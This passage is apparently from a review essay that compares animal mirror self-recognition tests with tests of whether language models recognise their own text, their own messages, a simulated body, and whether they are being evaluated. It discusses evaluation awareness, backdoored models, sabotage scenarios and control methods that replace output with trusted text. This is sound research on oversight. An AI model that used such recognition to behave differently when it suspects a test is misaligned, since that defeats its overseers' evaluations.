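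Mitchell and Anderson reply that human infants can tell their own bodies from other things by five months, but do not recognise themselves in mirrors until 10 to 19 months later. Infants therefore need something more to pass the mirror test, but it isn't necessarily a concept of self, since they may also need to learn how the movements they see in a mirror match the ones they feel.

### Pigeons and macaques that learned to pass

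Robert Epstein, Robert Lanza and B. F. Skinner tried to show that an animal could pass the mirror test by combining two habits. In *On Pigeons and People*, Epstein (1981) describes how they trained three pigeons in 10 to 15 hours over ten days. They gave the birds food for pecking blue dots stuck to parts of their bodies that they could see. Separately, they rewarded them for looking in a mirror and then turning to peck the place on the wall where a blue dot had just flashed. The birds never saw a mirror in training while they had a dot on their bodies.

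For the test, the researchers stuck a dot on each bird's breast and put a white bib around its neck, which covered the dot when the bird lowered its head to look. None of the birds pecked at the dot while the mirror was covered. Within seconds of seeing the mirror, they began bobbing and pecking at the part of the bib over the dot. One kept this up for more than six minutes without getting any food.

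Epstein concluded that "self-concept" was probably not a useful scientific category. He thought Gallup's chimpanzees must have acquired both habits before their test, one by touching their own bodies and the other by living with a mirror.

The pigeons show that a pass is hard to interpret without knowing the animal's history, but they are weaker evidence about how the chimpanzees passed, because nobody had rewarded the chimpanzees for touching marks. Monkeys are also a problem for Epstein's explanation. They groom themselves and can learn to turn away from a mirror to find food they have seen in it, but they do not combine these skills to find a mark on their faces. Mitchell and Anderson add that other researchers tried hard to repeat the pigeon result and could not. In *Self-recognition in pigeons revisited* (2014), pigeons did peck at marks on themselves, but according to *Investigating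 Behavioral Responses to Mirrors and the Mark Test*, they had been given food during training for pecking marks on their own bodies.

Training later worked with monkeys too. In 2015 Liangtang Chang and colleagues put rhesus macaques in front of a mirror, shone an irritating laser on their faces and rewarded them for touching the spot. Most of the trained monkeys then touched marks they could see but not feel. In a 2017 experiment, macaques passed after learning to reach for a spot of light they could see only in a mirror.

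The macaques also began using the mirror to look at parts of their bodies they normally could not see, which the researchers had not trained them to do. This goes further than the pigeons' performance and resembles the transfer tests used in metacognition research. The training may have taught the monkeys to recognise themselves, or it may have taught them a skill in matching sight with touch that is enough to pass the test without self-recognition. Either way, their earlier failures are poor evidence that macaques are incapable of a concept of self, because the monkeys either already had the capacity for one or had been failing a test of matching sight with touch.

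### Cleaner wrasse

The most disputed passes are by the cleaner wrasse, a small reef fish that eats parasites off larger fish. Masanori Kohda's group in Osaka put a brown mark on each wrasse's throat, where the fish could see it only in a mirror. Some then scraped their throats on the bottom of the tank.

Kohda's group chose wrasse partly because they look for small spots on skin all day. Gallup and James Anderson objected that the mark looked like a parasite, so the fish might be reacting to it without recognising themselves. In *If a fish can pass the mark test, what are the implications* (2019), Kohda's group replies that wrasse bite parasites they see on other fish, so a wrasse that took its reflection for another fish should have bitten the mirror.

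In *Fish, mirrors, and a gradualist perspective on self-awareness*, the primatologist Frans de Waal was not convinced by the evidence from wrasse. He notes that the fish swam upside down and repeated other odd movements up to 400 times a day in front of the mirror. A chimpanzee that moves oddly at a mirror may be checking whether the reflection copies it, but he thought it speculative to say this of the fish. Fish also have no hands to touch a mark with, so an observer has to judge whether a scrape is aimed at the mark.

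Later experiments answered some of the criticism. *Further evidence for the capacity of mirror self-recognition in cleaner fish* (Kohda, Sogawa and colleagues, 2022) reported that all 14 fish with a brown mark scraped their throats, but only when they had a mirror. They did not scrape when they saw another fish with the same mark, or when their own marks were blue or green and so looked less like parasites. In *Cleaner fish recognize self in a mirror via self-face recognition like humans*, all ten fish passed, scraping their throats about 2.9 times an hour. They had not scraped their throats before they were marked or before they could see the mirror. They also did not scrape other parts of their bodies more often, as they might have if the mirror had merely excited them.

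According to *The ability of teleost fishes to recognize individual faces*, the same wrasse were also shown photographs of themselves and of strangers. Before they had ever seen a mirror, they were aggressive toward both. After they passed the mark test, they were much less aggressive toward their own photograph. This is weaker evidence than the scraping, because a fish that has spent days at a mirror will find its own face familiar even if it doesn't know the face is its own.

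In the newest experiment, reported in *Rapid self-recognition ability in the cleaner fish* (2025), researchers marked nine fish before showing them a mirror for the first time. Most attacked their reflection at first, but six scraped their throats within hours, according to Tierwelt's *Putzerlippfisch erkennt sich im Spiegel* (2026). The researchers argue that associative learning would be too slow to explain this, and that the fish must therefore have been self-aware before they saw the mirror.

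That conclusion doesn't follow, because a few hours at a mirror give a fish thousands of chances to notice that the reflection moves when it does, and animals can learn some associations in far fewer. The speed is also hard to reconcile with Gallup's interpretation, because his chimpanzees took two or three days to start using the mirror to inspect themselves. Wrasse may recognise themselves faster than chimpanzees, but it seems more likely that the test depends heavily on skills that wrasse happen to have, such as spotting parasites.

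Nearly all the evidence on wrasse comes from Kohda's group, so it would help if other groups repeated the experiments. But the controls are now about as good as those in many ape studies, so it would be inconsistent to accept the same result as proof of a self-concept in chimpanzees but not in fish. Someone who finds a self-concept in fish implausible has a reason to doubt that the mark test detects one in any species.

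### Why failure is hard to interpret

An animal may fail the mirror test because it doesn't care about the mark. Researchers can check this by putting another mark where the animal can see it without a mirror. Gallup, Anderson and Shillito report that monkeys touch marks on their wrists or bellies but ignore those on their faces, so indifference to marks does not explain their failure. *Self-recognition in chimpanzees and orangutans, but not gorillas* used a similar check and concluded that gorillas could not recognise themselves. Other gorillas later passed, so even a failure in a well-controlled test may reflect the particular animals or conditions.

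Monkeys may also avoid looking at the reflection. *A modified mark test for own-body recognition in pig-tailed macaques (Macaca nemestrina)* (2010) points out that many primates treat a direct stare as a threat. Monkeys that avoid their reflection may never have studied their faces closely enough to know that a mark is new. Gallup and colleagues tried angled mirrors, which let a monkey see its face without meeting its own eyes, but these did not help. Animals that rely heavily on smell, such as dogs, may have little interest in how they look and might do better on a test that uses scent.

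Some failures cannot be due to the lack of a self-concept. Gallup cites people who were born with defective vision and gained normal sight through surgery. They at first reacted to their reflections as if seeing other people, although they obviously knew that they themselves existed. Many chimpanzees also fail, including 20 of the 30 that Povinelli's group tested. The same group found that chimpanzees touched and groomed themselves at the mirror more as they grew up, but much less in mature adulthood. Heyes asks whether anyone really believes that chimpanzees acquire a concept of self in youth and lose it in adulthood.

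### All-or-nothing or a matter of degree

Gallup usually treated the test as dividing humans and great apes from other primates. But he also suggested that animals might have different degrees of self-awareness and that the mirror test might have a high threshold. An easier test might then detect some self-awareness in monkeys.

De Waal prefers a gradual view, and some evidence supports it. In *Mirror Self-Recognition in Pigeons*, Wittek, Matsui and colleagues (2021) note that monkeys fail the mark test but respond differently to their reflection than to an unfamiliar monkey. They distinguish noticing that a reflection moves in time with one's own body from understanding that the reflection is oneself, and pigeons can do the first without the second.

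These abilities don't form a single scale from less to more self-awareness. Bradford (2026), in *Crabs can’t hide from an octopus with a mirror*, reports that octopuses can work out where an object is from its reflection alone. Monkeys can do this too, and it requires understanding mirrors well but not recognising oneself. Researchers can learn more by recording separately whether an animal notices matching movements, finds objects with a mirror, inspects its own body and recognises itself in a photograph.

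A simple pass or fail also hides how much individuals differ. *Evidence for mirror self-recognition in beluga whales (Delphinapterus leucas)* (Reiss, 2026) describes tests of four belugas at the New York Aquarium, using a mirror and, for comparison, a transparent surface. Two of them, a mother and her daughter, used the mirror to watch themselves. Both were then tested with real and sham marks, and only the mother passed, in one of the initial tests.

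## Self-recognition tests for language models

The mirror test used with animals involves marking the face, which a language model doesn't have, so researchers have had to decide what else could count as self-recognition. They use the term for three different abilities: recognising the model's own writing style, keeping track of which messages in a conversation are its own, and, if the model controls a simulated robot, identifying the robot's body in a mirror. A model could have one of these abilities without the others.

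Developers often use models to grade models' answers, and a model that recognised its own answers might favour them. Safety researchers also sometimes replace part of a model's output with text from a weaker, more trusted model. This may not work if the first model notices the replacement.

### Recognising one's own style

In 2024 two groups reached nearly opposite conclusions about whether language models can recognize their own text. Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng reported that models had some ability to tell their own text from text by people or other models, and that training could make them very good at it. Models that were better at this also preferred their own text more strongly. Tim Davidson and colleagues gave models a question with several answers and asked them to pick the one they had written. Long and Teplica (2025) report in *The AI in the Mirror* that no model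 did so consistently. The models instead picked the answer they thought was best, which would look like self-recognition whenever that answer happened to be their own.

*Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested whether ten models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, could recognize their own writing. Each model wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and another 100 of about 500 words. Each model then read the texts and said whether it had written each one. In a separate task, the models picked the author from a list of all ten.

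Each model had written a tenth of the texts, so a model that always denied being the author would be right 90% of the time. The ten models averaged 82% accuracy on the short texts and 72% on the long ones. When they picked the author from the list, they were right 10 to 11% of the time, about the same as guessing. They named a GPT or Claude model in 94.0% of their guesses about short texts and 97.7% about long ones, although those two families had written only 40% of the texts. Their written reasoning often linked these families with high-quality writing.

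A model can score below 90% on the yes-or-no task and still be able to recognise its own text. Suppose a model answers yes for half of its own texts and a tenth of everyone else's. It is five times as likely to answer yes if it wrote the text, but because only a tenth of the texts are its own, its accuracy is 0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 90% = 86%. A model that always answers no has no sensitivity and scores higher, at 90%, only because of its criterion.

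Picking from the list has a different problem, since it depends on the model recognizing its own name. In one case, GPT-5 ruled out "GPT-5" as an option, reasoning that it had not been released yet. *AwarenessBench* (2026) avoids this by not using names. A model is given one text it wrote and one a person wrote, labelled as the work of two "entities", and picks which entity it is. It then gets a new pair of texts and matches each to one of the entities. A model that can do only the second task can tell the two styles apart but can't identify which is its own.

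St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, attribute much of the disagreement about self-recognition to differences between the tests. They tested up to 21 models and gave a model's own texts and other models' texts equal weight, so that always answering "no" scored 50%. Models generally did better when they compared two texts than when they judged one alone. But they tended to claim the better text as their own, so they did very well when the other text came from a weaker model and fell below chance when it came from a stronger one.

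To separate recognition from quality, the researchers estimated how each model would do against an equally strong rival. They measured strength with ratings from Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. When models compared two texts, the estimate was above chance for 21 of 23 model configurations, and clearly above it for 17. This is the best evidence so far that models recognise something about their own text besides its quality. It is still indirect, because few pairs of models had nearly equal ratings, so the researchers had to fit a line through the results for all the rivals. The researchers also did not control for length. In an earlier study by Ackerman and Nina Panickssery, Llama 3 8B became worse at recognising its own text once the texts were about equally long.

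Most of these confounds have a counterpart in animal research.

| Other explanation for the result | Similar problem in animals | Control for models |
|---|---|---|
| The model nearly always says no, or nearly always says yes | An animal rarely declines, whatever it knows | Give its own texts and others' texts equal weight |
| It claims the better text | An animal uses the visible difficulty of a trial | Compare it with equally strong models |
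| It claims the longer text | An animal uses some other public cue | Make the texts equally long |
| It claims any text in a familiar style | An animal reacts to a mark on anyone | Include similar texts by other authors |

The last explanation is the hardest to rule out. G. (2026), in *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, had Llama 3.1 70B write one-sentence summaries of news articles, sometimes while playing a character. The model then judged, in its ordinary role as an assistant, whether it had written them. It gave a probability of 0.85 to 0.88 for summaries it had written as the assistant, 0.89 for those it had written as a librarian, and only 0.05 for those it had written as a pirate. It also gave a high probability for summaries written by Llama's base model. When it judged as the pirate, it gave a probability of 0.97 for summaries it had written as a dragon. The model seems to have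 been judging whether a text sounded like the character it was playing.

Training can even teach a model to identify another model's style as its own. St. Amand and colleagues trained GPT-OSS 20B, a small open model from OpenAI, to say that it had written a Qwen model's text. When it later ranked models' answers, it placed Qwen's an average of 1.14 places higher than before. A model trained to identify its own text may therefore have learned only to label a particular style as its own, much as Epstein's pigeons learned to peck at blue dots.

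In *Cognitive Surgery*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue that models have an awareness of their own text that their answers do not express. Three small models averaged 39 to 49% accuracy when judging single texts, which is worse than guessing. Their internal activations did differ between their own texts and others', though, and a method based on these differences raised the averages to between 66 and 88%. But this method uses labelled examples to work out who wrote a text, then edits the activations to make the model give that answer. The higher scores show that researchers can detect an author's style in the activations, which might be possible even if the model did not recognize any of the styles as its own.

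### Which messages are the model's own

A chat program gives a model the whole conversation as one long text. Labels show whether each message came from the user, the model or the system, which is the role developers use for instructions. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, tested what models do with these labels. They put the same short, neutral description in each of the three roles and compared the network's activations. For each layer they calculated

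R = distance between user and system versions ÷ average distance of the model's version from those two

If the user and system versions are 2 units apart and the model's version is 8 units from each, R is 0.25, so the model's version clearly stands apart. If all three are equally far apart, R is 1. The researchers calculated the same ratio for the user and system roles. They credited a model with a "self-index", an internal mark for its own messages, if its own role had the lowest ratio in at least 80% of the texts at some layer beyond the first third of the network.

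Of 25 open models, 13 had the mark. The researchers also asked each model who had written the message. They counted a model as recognising its messages if it answered "you" at least 10 percentage points more often for messages in its own role than for the others. All seven models that met this threshold had the mark, which would happen only 0.4% of the time if the mark and recognition were unrelated. The threshold is generous, however. In a later run, one of the seven, EXAONE 4.0.1, answered "you" for only 24% of its own messages.

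Li and colleagues edited the mark in six of the seven models to test whether recognition depended on it. In each layer, they found the eight directions in which activations differed most between the model's own messages and the user's, then replaced the values for the model's message in those directions with those for the user's. After this edit, the models identified at most 7% of their own messages as their own. They could still report the last number in a message and multiply two numbers, so the edit had not simply damaged the network. Editing random directions had much less effect. The reverse edit made models identify some of the user's messages as their own, though its success varied greatly.

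Perhaps the mark only helps a model answer questions about who wrote a message. Li and colleagues checked this with a number-guessing game that never asks:

1. The system message explains that one player, the setter, thinks of a secret number and the other guesses it.
2. The next important message announces that whoever wrote it is the setter. It appears either in the model's role or in the user's.
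3. The model takes its turn. If the announcement is in its own role, it should say "Go ahead". If it is in the user's, it should guess a number.

Two of the six models acted as the setter almost regardless of whose message it was, so the researchers did not test the edits on them. In each of the other four, at least one of the two edits changed the role the model took, always in the expected direction. When the announcement was its own, gpt-oss-120b acted as the setter in every game before the researchers removed the mark and in none afterwards. The game is a good transfer test because the models had to use the mark to decide what to do.

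However, the models recognised the role the researchers had assigned, not who had written the text. None of them had written the descriptions, so "you" counted as correct even though it was false as a statement about authorship. Anyone who could see the labels could get every answer right. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they tested assigned roles, and argue that these are what a model has to work with in ordinary use.

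The role label that marks text in a conversation as the model's has been compared to the signal that reduces a cricket's response to its own chirps. But the cricket's signal comes from its own command to chirp, whereas anyone who can edit a conversation can put the model's label on text it didn't write.

Formatting can also reveal which messages are the model's own. In Qwen3.8-27B, the chat format adds an empty reasoning section to the model's earlier messages. When this section was removed and the model answered without reasoning first, it claimed 10% of its messages as its own instead of 79%. Without this check, researchers might have concluded that the model was keeping track of its role when it was responding to the formatting. Similarly, the jackdaws in the mirror test were probably responding to the feel of their stickers. Some other models had the mark without any such formatting.

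Models also react when they are merely told that another player is a copy of themselves. In Long and Teplica's experiment, models decided how many of 10 points to put into a shared pot each round. When both players were instructed to put collective welfare first, GPT-4o contributed about 2.3 fewer points a round if the prompt said it was playing against GPT-4o, although the other player was actually Claude Sonnet 4. The difference fell to about 0.5 points when the researchers reworded the prompts and stopped asking for reasons. GPT-4o was responding to a name in the prompt, which did not require it to recognise anything about the other player.

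To test authorship, researchers have to keep the role the same and change who wrote the text. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) first found questions on which a model had a stable preference, for example for indie games over blockbusters. They then inserted text arguing for the other side into the model's reasoning, its answer or an earlier reply, and asked the model whether any of its messages had been tampered with. Claude Opus 4.5 detected 9 to 35% of these insertions, depending on where they were, and never disowned text it had written. With stronger prompting, it detected 95% of the insertions in its reasoning.

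The model could not have used the role label, but it may have used other public cues. Someone who knew that it preferred indie games could also have guessed that it had not written an argument for blockbusters. Three of the four models that did better than chance were more likely to detect an insertion that went against their preference. In longer transcripts of coding work, GPT-5.2 and Gemini models were more likely to claim successful attempts as their own than failed ones, which resembles the tendency to claim better text. Claude Opus 4.5 sometimes cited hidden formatting tags that the testing software had left in another model's messages.

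G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, provide better evidence of a private cue. They asked Llama 3.1 70B to think of a food and explain why it was interesting, but started its reply with "Haggis is". The model could report that someone else had supplied this opening. When the researchers replaced its activations for the user's request with those from a request to describe haggis, the model largely stopped reporting the insertion, although the text of the conversation had not changed. They also made the model deny choosing openings it had chosen itself, in all eight subjects they tried.

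Someone reading only the conversation could not have predicted these changes. The model seems to compare its reply with what it had been about to say, as Lindsey's earlier experiment with the word "bread" also suggested. This is closer to recognising authorship than anything in the tests of style, but it works only within a conversation, because a model that sees its own text in a new conversation no longer has the earlier activations to compare it with.

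### A body in a mirror

Ziliotto and colleagues adapted the mirror test for models that can process images. In their MIRROR benchmark, a model controls a simulated robot and sees from its point of view, but cannot see the robot's body directly. It has to use a mirror to find out what colour the body is, then walk to the cube of the same colour. There are three cubes, so a model that chose at random would be right a third of the time.

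The researchers also removed the mirror, gave the model a false statement about its colour, or added up to six other robots that might look the same. The table shows success rates for five of the eight models.

| Model | Mirror | No mirror | Mirror and false statement | Mirror and other robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90% | 52% | 14% | 67% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 71% | 14% | 43% | 67% |
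| Gemma4 26B | 57% | 10% | 29% | 19% |
| GPT 5.1 | 52% | 19% | 52% | 38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43% | 38% | 38% | 71% |

Removing the mirror has the same purpose as in the animal tests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still succeeded in 52% of episodes without it, but this could be luck rather than a sign that it had another way of finding out its colour. The scores are consistent with 21 episodes per condition, so 52% would be 11 successes. A model guessing among three cubes would do at least that well about 6% of the time, and with eight models in the study, it would not be surprising if one of them did. Sonnet's 19 successes with the mirror are much harder to explain by luck.

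More worryingly, Sonnet claimed a colour as its own in every episode without a mirror, although the prompt told it to keep exploring if it was uncertain. Qwen 3.6 Plus held back more often. It appears to have chosen a cube in only nine episodes and been right in three, the number expected from guessing. Not choosing was sensible, much like using an uncertainty response, but the benchmark counts it as a failure.

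Gemma4 26B saw the mirror in every episode with a clean view of it but succeeded in only 57%. Most of its failures came from not finishing the task. It named the correct colour at some point in about 90% of episodes, and it was right in 80% of the episodes it finished. Ziliotto and colleagues take such results as a sign that models look at the mirror without extracting the information they need, but that is probably not Gemma's main problem.

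The false statement, in the first line of the system prompt, told the model that it was a robot of the wrong colour. Sonnet saw the mirror in every episode with this line, yet its success rate fell to 14%. It may have given little weight to what it saw, but developers train models to treat the system prompt as an authority, so the test partly measures obedience. GPT 5.1 did equally well with and without the false statement, perhaps because it gave more weight to the mirror.

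*MirrorBench* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2026) stays closer to the original mark test. A model sees a marked body in a mirror and has to move a hand to the mark in small steps. The test has four levels, each with less help than the one before. The prompt at the easiest level tells the model that there is a mirror and explains how to reason about it, while the prompt at the hardest level mentions neither the mirror nor that the mark is on the model's own body.

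People succeeded every time. The best of 18 models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, reached the mark in 17% of trials across all levels, compared with 1.5% for random movements. It succeeded in 22% of trials with a human body but only 4% with a robot body, where random movements succeeded slightly more often.

These results seem far worse than those from MIRROR, but MirrorBench used older models and a harder physical task. A model in MirrorBench has to steer a hand in three dimensions by its reflection, with only ten steps to spare, while a model in MIRROR only has to read a colour and walk to a cube. Even strong models did poorly at the easiest level of MirrorBench, where the prompt explained almost everything, so their failures at the hardest level are weak evidence that they could not recognise themselves. They may instead have had trouble steering the hand. Researchers could check this by asking a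 model to reach a mark that it can see directly, as they do with animals.

Success is also hard to interpret because models have read about mirrors and mirror tests, whereas Gallup's chimpanzees had to learn what a mirror does by using one. In MIRROR, the model is prompted to identify its own colour "using mirror evidence", so it does not have to discover that there is a mirror.

The successful models had to get the robot's colour in each episode from the image, so imitating human text can't explain everything they did. But what they had learned from text could explain how they got from "the robot in the mirror is red" to "I am red", which is the step that interested Gallup. A model can make this inference from a general fact about mirrors, as a person might work out which dot on a map is their own position.

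Another model with the same images and the same list of moves could make the inference, so success would not show privileged access. A chimpanzee has a private cue because it feels its arm move while it watches the reflection, whereas the model learns about its earlier movements from a written history that anyone can read.

Researchers could reduce the influence of models' training data by replacing the mirror with something unfamiliar, just as Sohail and colleagues replaced the names of rock, paper and scissors with letters. Several shapes might move on a wall, with only one following the robot's movements after a short delay. That shape would also show the robot's colour, and the prompt would not mention reflections. To find the right shape, a model would have to try different movements and check which shape followed.

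## Knowing what it is and whether it is being tested

Developers can tell a language model what it is during post-training, so it doesn't need a mirror to find out. Knowing this is part of situational awareness, which means a model's knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances, and its use of that knowledge. A model may be able to repeat a fact about itself but not use it, so researchers have to test the two abilities separately.

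### Reciting a fact and applying it

In *Me, Myself, and AI* (2024), Rudolf Laine, Bilal Chughtai and colleagues introduced the Situational Awareness Dataset, which has over 13,000 questions in seven categories. All 16 models they tested did better than chance, but even the best, Claude 3 Opus, scored far below people on some tasks. Models trained as assistants did better than base models on these questions, though not on questions of general knowledge. Much of what the dataset measures therefore seems to come from post-training.

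The tasks differ in how much a model could get from text it remembers. The table describes four of them.

| Task | What remembered text could supply | What the model has to add |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether it is a person or a language model | The whole answer | Nothing |
| Read instructions addressed to several named models and follow the right one | Its own name | The choice of the instruction meant for it |
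| Say whether a passage comes from pretraining data or a conversation with a user | What each kind of text looks like | The link between the passage and its own situation |
| Predict the first token of an answer it would give | How people and other models tend to answer | Its own likely answer |

A model may answer the first question correctly just by repeating a sentence it learned. The second task is better because the model has to use its name to choose the right instruction, but anyone who knew the name could do the same, so the model doesn't need a private cue. Only the last task tests knowledge that an observer might lack, and Binder and colleagues later tested that ability much more thoroughly. The dataset has also been public since 2024, so newer models may have been trained on text about it.

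### A trait that no text describes

Researchers can rule out recall by giving a model a trait that nobody has written about. In *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Betley and colleagues did this by fine-tuning GPT-4o (training the finished model a little further) on multiple-choice questions about money. The answer was always the gamble in one version and always the safe option in another. None of the examples described these choices as risk-seeking or risk-averse.

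The researchers then asked the models about themselves. Those trained to choose gambles described themselves as bold, and those trained to choose safe options as cautious. A model trained to write code with security holes answered, "The code I write is insecure." Since the descriptions changed with the training, they didn't come just from text about GPT-4o or from exposure to many questions about gambling.

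An observer who had read the training examples could have described the models equally well, so the study doesn't establish privileged access in the strict sense. But the examples were not in the context window when the models answered, so the information must have come from changes training made to the network.

Those changes might not show self-knowledge. Training a network to prefer gambles could make bold words more likely everywhere, including in sentences about itself, much as an injected concept can push a model toward saying yes to any question. If so, the model should also describe other people as bold. Betley and colleagues also trained models to behave differently when playing different characters, and the models described each character's behaviour without mixing them up. This counts against a general shift toward bold words, though the models may still have learned a separate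 association for each character.

Some of the models had a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. These models could sometimes report having one, but by default they could not output the trigger.

Knowing how strong its trait is would be a more impressive feat for a model. Suppose three models gamble 60, 75 and 90% of the time. If they know themselves well, their ratings of their own boldness should rise in that order. Models that have only learned to call themselves bold might all give the same rating. Binder and colleagues provide some related evidence, as their trained models were calibrated when predicting their own behaviour.

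### Sorting tests from real use

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues measured it by having models judge whether each of 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets came from a test or from real use. They also gave the task to people.

They scored the judgements by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen test is rated more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen piece of real use. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. The best model reached about 0.83 and people about 0.92. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) cites these figures. If the ratings for tests and for real use follow bell curves of equal width, the scores correspond to a d′ of about 1.35 for the model and 2.0 for people.

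The people in this experiment were in effect the observers, and they did better than the models, so the results gave no sign that the models had information a reader of the transcripts lacked. The models were also judging other people's conversations, and Summerfield and colleagues objected that this doesn't require a model to know anything about its own situation.

Other researchers look for evaluation awareness inside the network by training a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, to separate test questions from real requests. But test questions often have a rigid layout, such as four lettered options, so a probe could learn to detect the layout instead. Devbunova checked this with Llama 3.1 8B by varying layout and purpose independently. One probe learned only from ordinary test questions and ordinary requests, and another learned from all four combinations in the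 table.

| What the probe read | Ordinary training: called a test | Training on all four: called a test |
|---|---|---|
| Test questions in the usual layout | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Test items written as conversation | 0% | 100% |
| Real requests written as conversation | 0% | 0% |
| Real requests rewritten as test questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The first probe had learned the layout. Rewriting real requests in formal academic language, without changing the layout, had almost no effect on it.

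Devbunova concludes that the second probe learned the underlying idea of a test, but it may have learned to recognise the four sources instead. The conversational test items came from a single collection of dialogues, and another AI model, DeepSeek-V3, had rewritten the real requests, perhaps leaving traces of its own style. Devbunova also gave both probes prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, which researchers use to test whether models will help with harmful requests, and neither probe classified any of them as tests. Since the second probe failed on this new kind of test, it probably hadn't learned anything as general as "this is a test".

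Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, used more closely matched prompts. They wrote 16 pairs, with one prompt in each telling the model it was talking to a real user and the other telling it that it was talking to an AI evaluator. They built a probe from the average difference in activations within these pairs and tested it on real conversations and on questions from an honesty test. In all six open models they studied, the probe's AUC was above 0.7 at the best layer, although it fell below 0.5 at some layers.

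This is a better transfer test because the probe was not trained on either kind of text. However, real conversations and honesty questions differ in many ways besides their purpose. The probe also worked to some extent in the base versions of two models, before any training as an assistant, so it may have been detecting a difference between kinds of writing that the models had learned in pretraining.

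The models' responses were only weakly related to the probe's readings. In every model, at least 93.9% of the responses to the honesty questions showed no sign of evaluation awareness. The correlation between a prompt's probe score and how clearly the response mentioned being tested never exceeded 0.19, and in four of the six models a random direction in the activations gave a correlation at least as strong.

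Even so, when the researchers steered four of the models toward the "evaluator" side, they wrote more about being tested. The average rating rose by 0.2 to 1.5 on a scale from 0 to 3. But steering a model toward a topic such as bread also makes it write about that topic, so an increase in talk about evaluators doesn't show that steering changed the model's assessment of its situation.

### The same tasks in both settings

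A fairer comparison would hold the task constant and change only whether it is a test. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) came close to this by using records of their own work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) describe the method in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*:

1. They summarised the tasks that staff had really given to Claude Code.
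2. They had a second model play the user, and make up the output of the software tools, while the model under study did the same tasks.
3. They showed the model a real transcript and a simulated one, and asked which was more likely to be a test.

Most of the models did worse than chance. The best, a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time, which corresponds to a d′ of about 0.4. In a variant of the experiment, the researchers loaded a single transcript into a model's context and asked whether the interaction had been a test. The models answered yes about equally often for the real and simulated versions of ordinary tasks.

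Even 62% may overstate how well Opus recognised a test. The real transcripts all came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, while each simulated one came from the model that was judging it. Opus could therefore have told the two kinds apart by the difference between its own writing style and Sonnet's. Comparing only transcripts by the same model would remove that cue.

The models did much better when the test scenarios gave them a chance to sabotage AI safety research, and their reasoning often mentioned how sensitive these situations were. Souly and colleagues distinguish suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by an unrealistic environment, such as tool output that looks fake. Matching the tasks removes the first kind. Recognising a dramatic scenario is weak evidence that a model can detect tests, because the model might be just as suspicious if a real user gave it the same task.

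### A suspicion rate needs a counterpart

Developers' system cards, published reports on a new model's abilities and risks, now often report evaluation awareness, but the figures measure different things. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites AISI results from the Claude Opus 4.6 card. That model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but said it thought it was being tested in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. A model that rarely mentions being tested may therefore still be able to recognise tests.

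*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses another measure from the card for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator examined readouts of the model's internal activity during simulated conversations, and a judge rated from 1 to 10 how strongly the model treated the situation as a test. A score of 6 or more meant that the readouts connected this awareness to a choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 scored that high in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

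*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) reports the highest figure. In 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend. Its suspicion was correct, but a model that always suspected a test would have scored 100%.

To find out whether the model can tell tests from real use, researchers also need to know how often it has the same suspicion in real use. The 96% is a hit rate, and the rate in real use would be the false-alarm rate. Suppose the model suspects a test in 90% of real tasks. Then

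d′ = z(0.96) − z(0.90) = 1.75 − 1.28 ≈ 0.5

If it does so in only 10% of real tasks, then

d′ = z(0.96) − z(0.10) = 1.75 + 1.28 ≈ 3.0

Both real-use rates are invented for the example. In the first case, the model can barely tell tests from real use, and its criterion leads it to label nearly everything a test. In the second, it tells them apart very well.

A model can have a sensitivity (d′) of 3.0 and still usually be wrong when it suspects a test, because tests are rare. If one task in 1,000 is a test and the model mistakes 10% of the other tasks for tests, it will have about 100 mistaken suspicions for every correct one. Researchers should therefore not treat high sensitivity as proof that a particular suspicion is justified.

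There are few measurements of suspicion in real use. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) says OpenAI has reported that models showed awareness of being in a simulation in 0.76% of OpenAI's internal use. This figure should not be combined with the 96%, because the two come from different developers' models and different tasks, and suspecting a simulation is not quite the same as suspecting an alignment evaluation. A useful comparison would apply the same definition of suspicion to the same model, preferably on the same tasks.

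Researchers can't reproduce the conditions of real use just by telling a model that it is in real use. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) found that models estimated a 15 to 55% chance that they were being evaluated, even when the system prompt said they were not. With no system prompt, their estimates were about the same or higher. The study suggests that models may have an innate evaluation awareness. But the prompt's statement was false, so the models may have been right to doubt it. They may also just be reluctant to rule anything out, which researchers could check by asking the same question during real use.

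### When the model mistakes real people for part of a test

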